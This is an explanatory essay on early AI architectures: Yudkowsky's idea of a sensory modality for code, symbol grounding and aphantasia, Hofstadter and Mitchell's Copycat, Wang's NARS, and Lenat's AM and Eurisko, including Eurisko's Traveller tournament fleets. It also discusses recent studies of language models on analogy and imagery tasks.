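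Code mattered most to Yudkowsky because it was the material the AI would have to improve. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time, and in May 2000 he explained the comparison with a tic-tac-toe program. A person reads the program line by line, recalls what each line should do, and works out from that what the whole should do. Unless the program is very small, the person loses track and begins to reason about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a modality for code would take in the whole program and its higher-level features at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

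A sensory modality for code might notice a missing check for a null pointer. A pointer stores the address of some data, but a null pointer leads nowhere, and a program that follows one usually crashes. The modality would register the missing check as the eye registers an edge, before any thought about whether it was a mistake. It might also perceive modularity, the division of a program into fairly independent parts, without having modularity as a goal. Yudkowsky suggested that the system could build such perceptions by running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give it a rough picture of how the line behaves. This method would find common behaviour quickly but miss a fault that appears for one input in a million.

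By this definition several existing programs fell short:

- An optimizing compiler, which translates a program into faster machine instructions, does some of the same analysis. Yudkowsky compared it to drawing software, which shares some abilities with the visual cortex but isn't one.
- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, extracted features from single positions and not from its whole tree of possible moves. As he understood it, it would not notice a pattern that recurred across the tree.
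- A spreadsheet represents a budget well, but it supports neither the forming of concepts nor introspection.

He also said that a modality can't do anything by itself, so Deep Blue wasn't one because it could play chess alone. He admitted that this doesn't follow from the definition. The better reason is that Deep Blue had no other parts that could use what it perceived. On that view, whether something is a modality depends largely on the system around it, and a compiler's analysis could become part of a modality if a larger mind learned from it.

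In 2002 Yudkowsky added a test of which features to extract, taken from Shepard's work on colour. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along some five to seven dimensions, so three kinds of colour receptor can't tell all surfaces apart. But 622 measurements of daylight showed that it varies along only three: bright to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three kinds of receptor are therefore just enough for the brain to correct for the lighting and see an object as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Biologists have other explanations for the third kind, such as that it helps primates find fruit among leaves. Yudkowsky concluded that a modality should extract whatever allows it to recognize the same thing as the same, and this conclusion doesn't depend on Shepard being right.

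Yudkowsky's example for code was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the thirtieth number by computing the two before it, then the two before each of those, and so on, which takes about 2.7 million steps in its simplest form. Another keeps the last two numbers and adds them about thirty times. He wanted a modality to see these as one piece of code in two "orientations", as people see one chess pawn from two sides. In Marr's terms, the programs share a computation but use different algorithms, and the choice of algorithm determines whether the program finishes in time. A useful sense for code would have to show both the shared computation and the difference in algorithms. No method can decide for every possible pair of programs whether they do the same thing, but Yudkowsky expected a modality to work only on the sorts of program that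 people and AIs write. He thought one that worked equally well on all programs was probably extracting the wrong features.

The blog post *Sensory modality for code* later tried to specify the modality. Its starting example is a camera above a game of robot soccer. The software finds patches of colour, groups them into robots, works out their positions on the field and tracks them, discarding everything else, such as the robots' texture. The equivalent for code would replace a group of lines with a box labelled with what the lines do, then group the boxes in the same way. The blogger got stuck on the labels, which have to keep what the code does and drop how it was written, because nobody had explained how a program could tell the two apart.

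Language models have since learned to write programs from examples, with no separate modality for code. In 2025 Anjiang Wei and colleagues gave 19 of them a test similar to the Fibonacci one, asking whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs always produce the same results. Guessing would be right half the time. In the two hardest categories the best scores were 63.8 and 76.2 percent, and the models often relied on how similar the two programs looked. Newer models may do much better, but these learned to write code well before they could reliably tell whether two programs do the same thing.

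### Words that lead only to other words

The virtual worlds were also part of Yudkowsky's answer to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the tokens inside a system come to be about anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. A semantic net has the same problem if its tokens link only to other tokens. Yudkowsky illustrated this by imagining someone renaming every token at random. Nobody could then tell whether "G0025" had meant a hamburger or a chair.

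In Harnad's solution, a mind stores copies of what its senses receive and learns to pick out the features that stay constant across all examples of a category. The names of these categories are its first symbols, and it can combine them to define others. Someone who already recognizes horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize one at first sight.

Yudkowsky complained that much discussion of the symbol grounding problem assumed a design that starts with symbols and adds grounding afterward. The complaint applies to programs that loosely attach a semantic net to a robot's sensors, but not to Harnad, who, like Yudkowsky, started from perception. Yudkowsky added the idea that a symbol can produce an image as well as recognize one.

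Yudkowsky also borrowed from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people understand abstract things through bodily experience, as when they speak of a purpose as a destination. In a 1999 book they described a pattern they call source-path-goal and listed inferences that come with it. For example, anyone who has travelled a route to a certain point has been at every earlier point on it, and anyone who goes from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C. Yudkowsky argued that a mind with a visual modality doesn't have to store an endless list of such statements, because it can derive them by picturing the journey.

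The example is weaker than it looks, because a few general rules about order would produce every inference on the list. Imagery is more useful where many facts interact, such as working out whether a sofa will fit around the bend in a staircase. A program with exact measurements could calculate that too, so the argument supports giving an AI some way to simulate space, whether or not the simulation resembles a picture.

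### People without images

Some people who try to picture a triangular light bulb see nothing. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues coined the term aphantasia for a lifelong inability to form visual images at will. A 2022 study by Carla Dance and colleagues found it in about 4 percent of people, including those whose images are only dim. There is evidence besides self-reports. When each eye sees a different pattern, most people see one at a time, and are more likely to see one they have just imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2018 that imagining a pattern had no such effect in fifteen people with aphantasia.

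People with aphantasia think perfectly well. One of them is Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar. Zeman had earlier studied a retired surveyor, known as MX, who lost his imagery late in life. MX solved mental rotation problems like Shepard and Metzler's correctly, but his times didn't rise with the angle in the usual way, which suggests he used another method. In a 2024 study by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, people with aphantasia were slower than others at mental rotation but more accurate.

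People with aphantasia, who report no visual imagery, can still think, which refutes the idea that thought needs visual pictures that a person can inspect. But Yudkowsky claimed that thought needs sensory modalities, of which sight is one. Studies of blind people partly support him. Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback reported in 1976 that people blind from birth, like sighted people, took longer to compare two shapes when the angle between them was larger, even though they compared them by touch. Yudkowsky could also argue that people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them.

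Two brain studies from 2025 are relevant to that reply. Shuai Chang and colleagues asked people with aphantasia to try to imagine simple patterns, and could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern each person was attempting. But this activity differed from that produced by seeing the patterns. Jianghao Liu and colleagues found that the fusiform region was active in people with and without aphantasia, but communicated less with frontal and parietal areas in those with it. So people with aphantasia have some visual information, perhaps in a less sensory form. Yudkowsky's account of the light bulb requires more than that, because the mechanisms that detect real sharp glass must also respond to imagined sharp glass. People who lack such images presumably know that a glass pyramid could cut them, so there is at least one other way to reach that conclusion.

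### Models trained mostly on text

Language models are a harder test, because the earliest successful ones had no senses. They resembled Harnad's learner with the dictionary, except that they had billions of sentences to compare. They learned to use words well enough to answer questions about glass, sofas and staircases.

The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argued in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that this success is misleading. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system could instead learn a rule of grammar that allows "the apple is in the fridge" and never the reverse. It would need a separate rule for every such case, though a large enough body of text might supply them all. Yudkowsky had mocked this strategy by imagining a project to store every sum in a table, but Spiegel conjectures that something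 like the table works for language.

His main opponents point to a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predictions changed to match. Spiegel replied that a list of moves fixes the state of an Othello board exactly, while no text fixes the state of the world. He also noted that the model had learned rules that don't always hold, such as treating a square as empty because its name hadn't appeared before a certain other one. The Gradient essay offers no new experiment, and its explanation has trouble with problems that no earlier text contains.

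In 2025 Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales tested language models on dozens of new puzzles modelled on a 1989 experiment by Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. A typical puzzle reads: imagine a capital B, turn it a quarter turn to the left, put a triangle of the same width below it, pointing down, and remove the horizontal line. The result is a heart. Psychologists had thought that such puzzles could be solved only with imagery. The best models, working from written instructions, scored significantly above the average of 100 people, and did better when they could reason at greater length in words. This favours Pylyshyn's view over Kosslyn's, since it suggests that descriptions are enough to solve the puzzles. But many leading models had by then been trained on images as well as text, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

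Qihui Xu and colleagues addressed that question more directly, also in 2025, by comparing people's ratings of about 4,400 words with models' ratings. The ratings matched well on qualities that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They matched less well on what a thing looks or smells like, and least on what people do with it using their hands or feet. Models that had also been trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

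## Fluid concepts and the Copycat program

Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about short strings of letters, is based on the idea that understanding a situation is like seeing it, because a few relevant concepts come to mind while the rest stay dormant. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), started the project in 1983, and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell wrote the program. Yudkowsky counted Copycat among AI's five big wins and used several of Hofstadter's ideas. Pei Wang, whose reasoning system went into Goertzel's Webmind, was also Hofstadter's student.

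Hofstadter wanted to explain what he called the fluidity of human concepts. In her doctoral thesis, *Copycat*, Mitchell (1990) gave the example of asking, when Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, who the First Lady of Great Britain was. The usual definition, the wife of the president, fits nobody, because Britain has no president. One good answer is Thatcher's husband, Denis, which a person reaches by replacing "president" with "prime minister" and "wife" with "husband". Hofstadter called such a replacement a slippage. People make slippages under pressure, when the obvious concept doesn't fit, and they usually slip to a closely related one.

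### A world of letters

In a Copycat puzzle, the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another string in the same way. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? When Mitchell put this to 22 students, 21 answered ijl. They had seen the change as "replace the rightmost letter by the next one in the alphabet". Someone very literal could answer ijd, by replacing the last letter with d, or leave ijk unchanged because it contains no c.

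*The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), a memo proposing the project, describes the alphabet as a line with two ends, so z has no successor. The program is given each letter's immediate neighbours, but not the letters' shapes or sounds, or the words they form. It also can't use arithmetic facts, such as that t comes eleven places after i.

### How the program works

The program has three main parts, and a number called the temperature controls how randomly it makes its choices.

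The Slipnet is Copycat's long-term store of concepts. It has about 60 nodes, including the 26 letters, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Each link between two nodes has a length, and a shorter link makes a slippage between its two concepts more likely. The lengths change during a run. For example, the link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labelled "opposite", which is itself a node. When that node becomes active, every link with that label shortens, so one discovery about opposites makes other slippages between opposites easier. Nodes pass activation to their neighbours and then lose it. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave each node a fixed "conceptual depth", which measures how far the concept is from anything directly visible. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deeper concepts lose activation more slowly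 and resist slippage more.

The Workspace at first contains only the puzzle's letters and a few simple descriptions, such as "leftmost". The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, correspondences between one string and another, and a rule describing how the first string changes.

The Coderack holds codelets, the small programs that do this work. Mitchell's version has 24 types, and building a structure usually takes three of them in turn. For example, a scout finds a possible bond, and a tester measures how strong it would be. Then a builder tries to add it, and may have to defeat an existing structure that conflicts with it. Some codelets search for anything of interest, while others come from active concepts in the Slipnet and look for more examples of those concepts. After every 15 codelets, the program updates the Slipnet and adds new codelets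 to the rack.

Each codelet has an urgency, and the program picks the next one to run at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to be chosen. *The Copycat Project*, a later chapter by Hofstadter and Mitchell with the same title as the memo, contrasted this with HEARSAY II, which had partly inspired their design but always ran the action with the highest estimated priority. Suppose a hundred codelets of urgency 1 support one reading of a puzzle and a single codelet of urgency 20 supports another. A scheduler that always runs the most urgent codelet would run the urgency-20 codelet first. Copycat, if its odds are exactly proportional to urgency, picks one of the hundred five times out of six.

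Temperature runs from 100, when the program has found no order in the puzzle, down towards 0, when strong structures connect everything. In the published code, an option with score s gets the weight

s^((100 − T)/30 + 0.5)

where T is the temperature. If one letter scores twice as high as another, the program picks it 59 percent of the time at temperature 100, 82 percent at 50 and 92 percent at 10. It therefore explores widely at first and commits itself as the evidence builds up. The temperature can also go back up if the program destroys structures or gets stuck.

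### From abc to xyz

Most people first answer that xyz becomes xya, treating the alphabet as a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out to see what a program does when the obvious answer fails.

1. The program starts at temperature 100 with three unstructured strings. Codelets find that d has replaced c, and they build successor bonds from a to b and from b to c. "Successor" becomes active and sends out codelets that find the same bonds in xyz.
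2. Other codelets match the letters by position, a with x, b with y, and c with z. The temperature falls.
3. A rule-building codelet fills in the template "Replace ___ by ___", usually with the deeper of the available descriptions. The result is "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
4. The program applies the rule to xyz and fails, because z has no successor.
5. The temperature rises sharply, which makes existing structures easier to destroy. Codelets also concentrate on z, the source of the trouble, and one of them may attach the description "last in the alphabet".
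6. The letter a is first in the alphabet. "First" and "last" are opposites, so a codelet can match a with z across the two strings. This activates "opposite" and shortens all the links with that label.
7. The letter c now corresponds to x. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", and the program reads xyz backwards from z.
8. The slippages turn the rule into "Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

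Steps 5 to 7 depend on chance, and most runs end differently. Mitchell ran the program 1,000 times on this puzzle. In 98 percent of the runs it tried to find a successor for z, and it hit this obstacle an average of nine times per run.

| Answer | How the program reached it | Frequency in 1,000 runs | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyd | Changed the rule to "replace the rightmost letter by d" | 771 | Higher than for wyz |
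| wyz | Reversed both position and alphabetical order | A distant second | 14 |
| yyz | Reversed position but still used the successor | Third | 44 |
| dyz, xyy, xyz, yzz | Mixed a flexible step with a rigid one, left the string alone, or grouped letters badly | Rare | Roughly 33 to 74 |

A low final temperature means that the program found a coherent set of structures, so Copycat's designers treated it as the program's rating of its answer. The answer with the best rating is not always the most common one. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) reports 1,000 runs on the problem "If abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become?" The program answered mrrkkk in 705 runs, with an average final temperature of 43, and mrrjjjj in only 42 runs, with an average of 21. The rarer answer depends on noticing that the groups of letters have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the last should grow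 to 4.

For the easy ijk puzzle, the average final ratings of ijl and ijd were close, at 17 and 23, although people think ijd is much worse. Mitchell traced this fault to her formula, which gave too little weight to the strength of the rule.

Mitchell also gave the xyz puzzle to 34 students and asked for an alternative to xya. Some gave more than one answer. Nine left the string unchanged, eight answered xyy, five answered xyd, five dropped the z, and only one answered wyz. Copycat can produce some of these answers but not others. For example, it can't drop the z because it has no way to delete anything. Mitchell compared only the range of answers and did not claim that the frequencies should match. That is a fair limit, but it means the survey can't show that people reach their answers the same way the program does.

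### What Yudkowsky took from Hofstadter

In his "big wins" message, Yudkowsky summarizes Copycat by saying that bonds and groups give an analogy its coherence. This describes the program's Workspace fairly well but leaves out slippage, which Hofstadter considered central.

The best-documented borrowing is the codelet. Hofstadter's 1984 memo uses the word for small pieces of code that a system creates and then runs in a random order weighted by urgency. Yudkowsky used the same word in his plans of 1998 to 2000 for the small programs that would notice facts inside a domdule. Hofstadter and Mitchell called their general-purpose searchers "noticers". Yudkowsky's short definition of a domdule mentions only the noticing, but codelets in Copycat also compete, and some tear structures down, which allows the program to abandon a bad reading.

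The term "knobs" comes from Hofstadter's essays of the early 1980s on creativity. He thought that much invention is variation on a theme, and he pictured a concept as a machine with knobs that a person can turn. The creative step is often discovering a knob that nobody knew was there. Yudkowsky used the word in this sense when he guessed that his mind had found or created a knob for the sharpness of a glass edge. But Hofstadter also argued that no fixed set of knobs could capture a concept. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written a program that varied the shapes of letters through a few dozen settings, and Hofstadter replied that people would always recognize some new letter A that the settings couldn't produce. So a designer who wants knobs also needs a way to make new ones, which Yudkowsky's phrase "found or created" doesn't explain.

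*Gödel, Escher, Bach* also raised the question of what symbols are made of. One of its dialogues compares a brain to an ant colony. No ant knows anything about the colony's situation, but teams of ants carry information from place to place, and a symbol is a pattern at a still higher level that can trigger other symbols. On his website's recommendations page, Yudkowsky called the book the most awesome he had ever read, so it probably shaped how he thought about the gap in his 1998 design, which was how the machine would form its symbols. But any designer would have faced that problem, and his answer, concepts that act on mental imagery, differs from Hofstadter's because he did not expect symbols to emerge by themselves from the level below.

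In 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers, with Robert French and Hofstadter, criticized AI programs that start from ready-made representations. BACON, for example, rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. But its programmers had given it only those two quantities, whereas Kepler had spent years working out which quantities mattered. They also criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. The program matches descriptions that people have already written in a logical notation. They argued that most of the work of making an analogy is choosing the descriptions, and that a program can't do this separately from finding the analogy.

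Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, that AI researchers built their programs too close to the token level. He knew Hofstadter's work, which probably had some influence on him. But Hofstadter's group wanted programs that build a new description for each situation, whereas Yudkowsky wanted concepts with sensory machinery beneath them. Copycat doesn't have this machinery. Its node for the letter a is a token with links, much like a node in the semantic nets he rejected.

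### One flow in place of a search

The largest change is that Yudkowsky's design has no equivalent of Copycat's temperature, a single number that measures how ordered the whole system is and sets how random its choices are. Copycat builds, destroys and rebuilds structures until it settles on a coherent reading, whereas Yudkowsky's holonic conflict resolution is closer to a single pass from high-level features down to low ones.

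He preferred this for its speed. The number of codelets Copycat runs does not show how long a thought would take, because the codelets stand for processes that would run in parallel in a brain. Copycat could therefore still model a quick thought, even though in Mitchell's published run on mrrjjj it had used 480 codelets without settling on a reading.

The two designs may suit different tasks. Picturing a triangular light bulb takes less than a second, while finding wyz can take a person minutes and requires giving up a reading that had looked right. A single downward flow can't do that, so Yudkowsky would have to leave the xyz puzzle to deliberation, the layer in which one thought follows another.

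### Pei Wang and NARS

Wang is a more direct link between Hofstadter and the general AI designers. He helped translate *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese and later completed his doctorate under Hofstadter at Indiana University, in 1995. Their programs are less closely connected than the two men, because Wang began developing his ideas in China in the 1980s, before he met Hofstadter. Wang's program, NARS, has a logic at its core and, unlike Copycat, does not make analogies between letter strings.

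Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt while short of knowledge and computing time. NARS therefore can't assume that any general statement is certain, and it stores each one with two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, then

frequency f = w⁺/w, and confidence c = w/(w + 1).

If NARS has evidence about ten birds and nine of them fly, "birds fly" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the only evidence is one flying bird, the frequency is 1 but the confidence is only 0.5.

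The rules of inference combine these numbers. Suppose that "ravens fly" and "ravens are birds" each have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. From these NARS infers "birds fly" with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.45, because one kind of bird provides little evidence about all birds. If penguins provide an equal amount of evidence against "birds fly", NARS adds the two amounts together. The frequency falls to 0.5 because the evidence is evenly split, and the confidence rises to 0.62 because there is more evidence in total.

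NARS cannot draw every possible conclusion in the time available. It picks its next task and the knowledge to apply to it at random, favouring items of high priority, and adjusts priorities as it goes. Wang compared this to Copycat's parallel terraced scan, Hofstadter's term for testing many possibilities quickly and then testing only the promising ones more thoroughly. Unlike Copycat, NARS learns from one task to the next.

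The 1992 criticism of ready-made representations applies to NARS too. Somebody has to tell it in a formal language that ravens are birds before it can reason about them. Wang held that a term's meaning is the system's experience with it, so a term gains meaning as more statements involve it. This view is closer to the learner with the Chinese dictionary than to Yudkowsky's layers of perception, although Wang allowed that the experience could also come from sensors. After Webmind, Goertzel's systems used a logic based on probability theory instead.

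### Objections to Copycat

The most obvious objection is that the domain is tiny. Hofstadter replied in 1984 that it was an "ideal gas", a simplified case that physicists study because it shows general laws clearly. He and Mitchell later explained that "successor" stands for any relation between two different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of", and that a successor group such as abc stands for something like a family. But physicists know how far real gases depart from the ideal one because they have measured both, and nobody has made the same comparison between letter strings and everyday analogies. In 2001 Mitchell wrote that the approach still had to be shown to work in realistic situations, which need many more concepts. She cited two related programs as grounds for optimism, one that dealt with objects on a café table and one that designed typefaces, but these also worked in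 small artificial worlds.

Critics also objected that Copycat's designers had built the intelligence into the program. Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote that the early advocates of analogy as perception never produced a program that put the theory into practice, and relied on hand-coded representations for toy problems. This is partly unfair, because Copycat itself groups the two k's at the end of iijjkk. But its designers supplied all the concepts. They chose the 60 nodes, linked the opposites and set the depth of each concept, and they admitted giving high depths to concepts that kept turning up in good solutions. Because they had already linked "first" to "last" and "successor" to "predecessor" under one label, the program had much of what it needed to reach the answer wyz before it started.

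Burns and Holyoak (1994) tried Copycat's puzzles on ACME, a program in which possible pairings between two situations strengthen or weaken one another until a consistent set remains. Mitchell had criticized ACME for considering too many pairings and for using representations made to fit each problem. Given only knowledge that Copycat also has, ACME produced the most common answers of both people and Copycat, along with some human answers that Copycat cannot reach. Holyoak had helped create ACME, so he was defending his own program, but the result shows that a program can produce these answers without codelets and temperature.

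Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended the Structure-Mapping Engine, which matches descriptions without building them. They thought that most of the specific arguments against it were wrong, and that "analogy is high-level perception" was too vague to be useful as a technical proposal. Separating matching from building descriptions lets the same matcher work on any subject once something else supplies the descriptions. Hofstadter's group made the stronger case about what remains to be done, because supplying the descriptions is the hard part.

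Copycat also doesn't learn. It begins every run in the same state, and the Slipnet never gains a node. Hofstadter and Mitchell conceded that it did not model learning in the usual sense, but said the project did concern learning if the word includes adapting one's concepts to a new situation. That broader sense still doesn't cover how anyone acquires a concept, the question a designer of general AI most needs answered.

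Copycat also keeps no record of its failures within a run, which is why it tries nine times to find a successor for z. Marshall (1999), another of Hofstadter's students, addressed this in Metacat, an extension of Copycat that monitors its own activity. Anyone can still try the original design in fargonauts' *copycat*, a Python version. In its sample output, ten runs on ppqqrr give ppqqss six times, with an average temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times, at 37.3.

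### Language models and strange alphabets

Letter-string puzzles became a test for language models in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved them more often than university students did. GPT-3 had no Slipnet or hand-written list of concepts, but its training text included many examples of the ordinary alphabet and possibly similar puzzles.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this by changing the alphabet, in work published in 2025. For example, if b and u trade places, part of the alphabet runs s, t, b, v. The usual change from abc to abd replaces the last letter with the next one, so rst should now become rsb. Someone who ignores the new order answers rsu. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the GPT models did worse with the altered ones. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked people's general ability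 to make analogies.

Webb and his colleagues replied, also in 2025, that the altered puzzles test counting as well, because finding the next letter in an unfamiliar list requires keeping track of positions. Language models of that generation did this badly. When GPT-4 could write and run short programs to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. Difficulty with counting explains many of the errors, but people in the experiment needed no such help. GPT-4 seems to have often found the right rule and then failed to carry it out.

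In another study published in 2025, Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and colleagues compared models with children and adults on problems using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of arbitrary symbols. The children and adults transferred what they could do with familiar letters to the unfamiliar lists, but the models were much worse at this. All these studies tested models that are several generations old. Later models write out long working before they answer, which should help with this kind of counting. Copycat would handle a new alphabet perfectly if somebody changed the links between its letters, but that person would have done the learning for it.

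The tests also score answers only as right or wrong, so a model might pass them without the sense of quality that interested Hofstadter most. His xyz puzzle has no official solution, but a good solver should be able to see why wyz is a better answer than xyd.

A 2025 study by Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues bears on the old question of what symbols are made of. They examined how an open model from Meta solved abstract rule problems, including letter strings. Components in its early layers turned particular items into something like variables, such as "the item that appears first and third". Later components worked out the pattern among the variables, and others then converted the result back into a particular item. These components emerged from training on text, without anyone designing them.

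### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter dismissed language models until recently. In 2022 he and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It answered them as if they made sense, and Hofstadter wrote that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

Hofstadter's two best-known recent statements on AI are very different in tone. In a June 2023 podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that the speed of progress terrified him, and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. In July he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the text vague and untrue to his real reasons, and warned against letting machines stand in for human writers. The two statements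 are compatible, since a powerful system can still imitate a particular person badly.

In the interview, Hofstadter said he was most surprised by how language models work. He had long believed that thought depends on loops in which higher levels act back on lower ones, and Copycat has such a loop between its concepts and its Workspace. A language model computes each word in a single one-way pass through its layers. Yudkowsky's design is closer to this than Copycat is, because it also has a single flow between layers, although that flow runs down from concepts to imagery. Language models do have one loop, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next.

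## Eurisko and heuristics that modify themselves

Eurisko, the last of Yudkowsky's five big wins, could add to its concepts and rules, whereas Copycat starts every run with the same concepts and the same kinds of codelet. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko at Stanford University. Its heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search, could create, edit and delete other heuristics. No earlier program came closer to the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

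### AM, the program before it

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which earned Lenat his doctorate in 1976. The journalist George Johnson described it in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and a few hundred heuristics. One was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was that a concept with very few examples might need a more general version. AM combined and altered concepts without a theorem to prove, and kept those its heuristics rated as interesting. It got from sets to counting, addition, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers this way. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, the still unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

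After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. It began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and when he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. He decided that the program should find its own heuristics. He expected this to be easy, since AM could treat heuristics as one more subject to explore.

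For years the results were terrible. Lenat explained why in *EURISKO* (1983), and his explanation also accounts for AM's success. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. These programs were written in Lisp, the usual programming language of AI research. The definition of "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" produces the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was searching among small Lisp programs, and many of these define useful mathematics because Lisp has mathematical roots.

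The edits worked less well as AM's definitions grew from two lines to half a page. Heuristics were even harder to edit, because the condition or action of a single heuristic could fill more than a page, and almost any change ruined it. To fix this, Lenat divided the code into small labelled pieces. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he created a separate place for final messages and moved the printing commands there. Over six years the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce working heuristics.

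### Units, agendas and worth

Eurisko keeps each concept in a "unit", a named record with labelled slots. The following entries come from its unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game.

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical object in the game | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, down from 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
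| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | How useful this record has been to the program |
| Rarity | 1 in 9 | Of nine weapons that the program examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | Lenat | The person or heuristic that made the record |

Worth in Eurisko runs from 0 to 1,000. Energy guns lost most of their worth because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to stop them. Eurisko concluded instead that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although it was not the reason energy guns had failed.

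Heuristics are units too, so one heuristic can work on a weapon, a number or another heuristic. Each type of slot also has its own unit, which lets the program invent new types of slot.

Eurisko works in three nested loops. It first chooses a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. A typical task is to find prime numbers that read the same backwards. The program re-rates the top task, because its reasons may be out of date, and returns it to the list if its rating drops below the second task's. Eurisko then gathers the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, runs those that apply, and reviews the outcome. After a failure it may add new tasks whose success would help the failed one succeed later.

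Lenat stored this control procedure in units as well, so that Eurisko could rewrite it. Every attempt produced bugs, which he attributed partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming.

### One mutation

Lenat traced what happened to a heuristic called H12. A heuristic has a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test of whether it really is.

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic advised trying to generalize any operation with a good record, so Eurisko put "generalize H12" on an agenda.
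2. When the task came up, a further heuristic noticed that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, so that the test would pass if any one condition held.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the slow test no more often than before. Its quick test did not run noticeably faster either.
4. Eurisko deleted the copy. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND by OR in a heuristic's conditions, another never to generalize a quick test, and a third never to change the main connective in any slot.
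5. Most of these were too sweeping. Eurisko therefore followed each of them only some of the time and recorded how well they did. The first, and a variant of the second, became permanent.

AM could have made the bad copy, but it had no way to turn the failure into advice about future edits.

Learning of this kind takes a lot of computing time. Eurisko detected that running a heuristic on other heuristics took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Lenat explained that testing one heuristic might require creating and testing a dozen concepts. Testing a heuristic about heuristics must take longer still, since it has to be tested on a sample of heuristics.

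### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous through a war game called Traveller. Players designed a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, under rules that filled about 200 pages, then fought one another in a knockout tournament. Each ship had some 50 adjustable features, such as armour, fuel and weapons. Ten settings for each feature would give 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, too many for any program to try.

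Lenat added 146 units describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and compared winner with loser to guess which difference had mattered. Its first changes were random, but it soon developed rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour, and used them to choose later changes. According to Johnson, it simulated some 10,000 battles.

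The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships, close to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated to be the best. Their enormous guns were poor value against Eurisko's fleet because each sank only one cheap ship per round. In a typical battle, the count went from 96 against 20 to about 81 against 15 after the first round, 70 against 11 after the second, and 46 against 1 after the fourth.

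Eurisko also put a lifeboat in the fleet, because one had survived round after round of a simulation by being too small and nimble to hit. It then designed another ship to destroy enemy lifeboats. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave the lifeboat in front, repair everything else behind it and start again. His opponent did some calculations and gave up.

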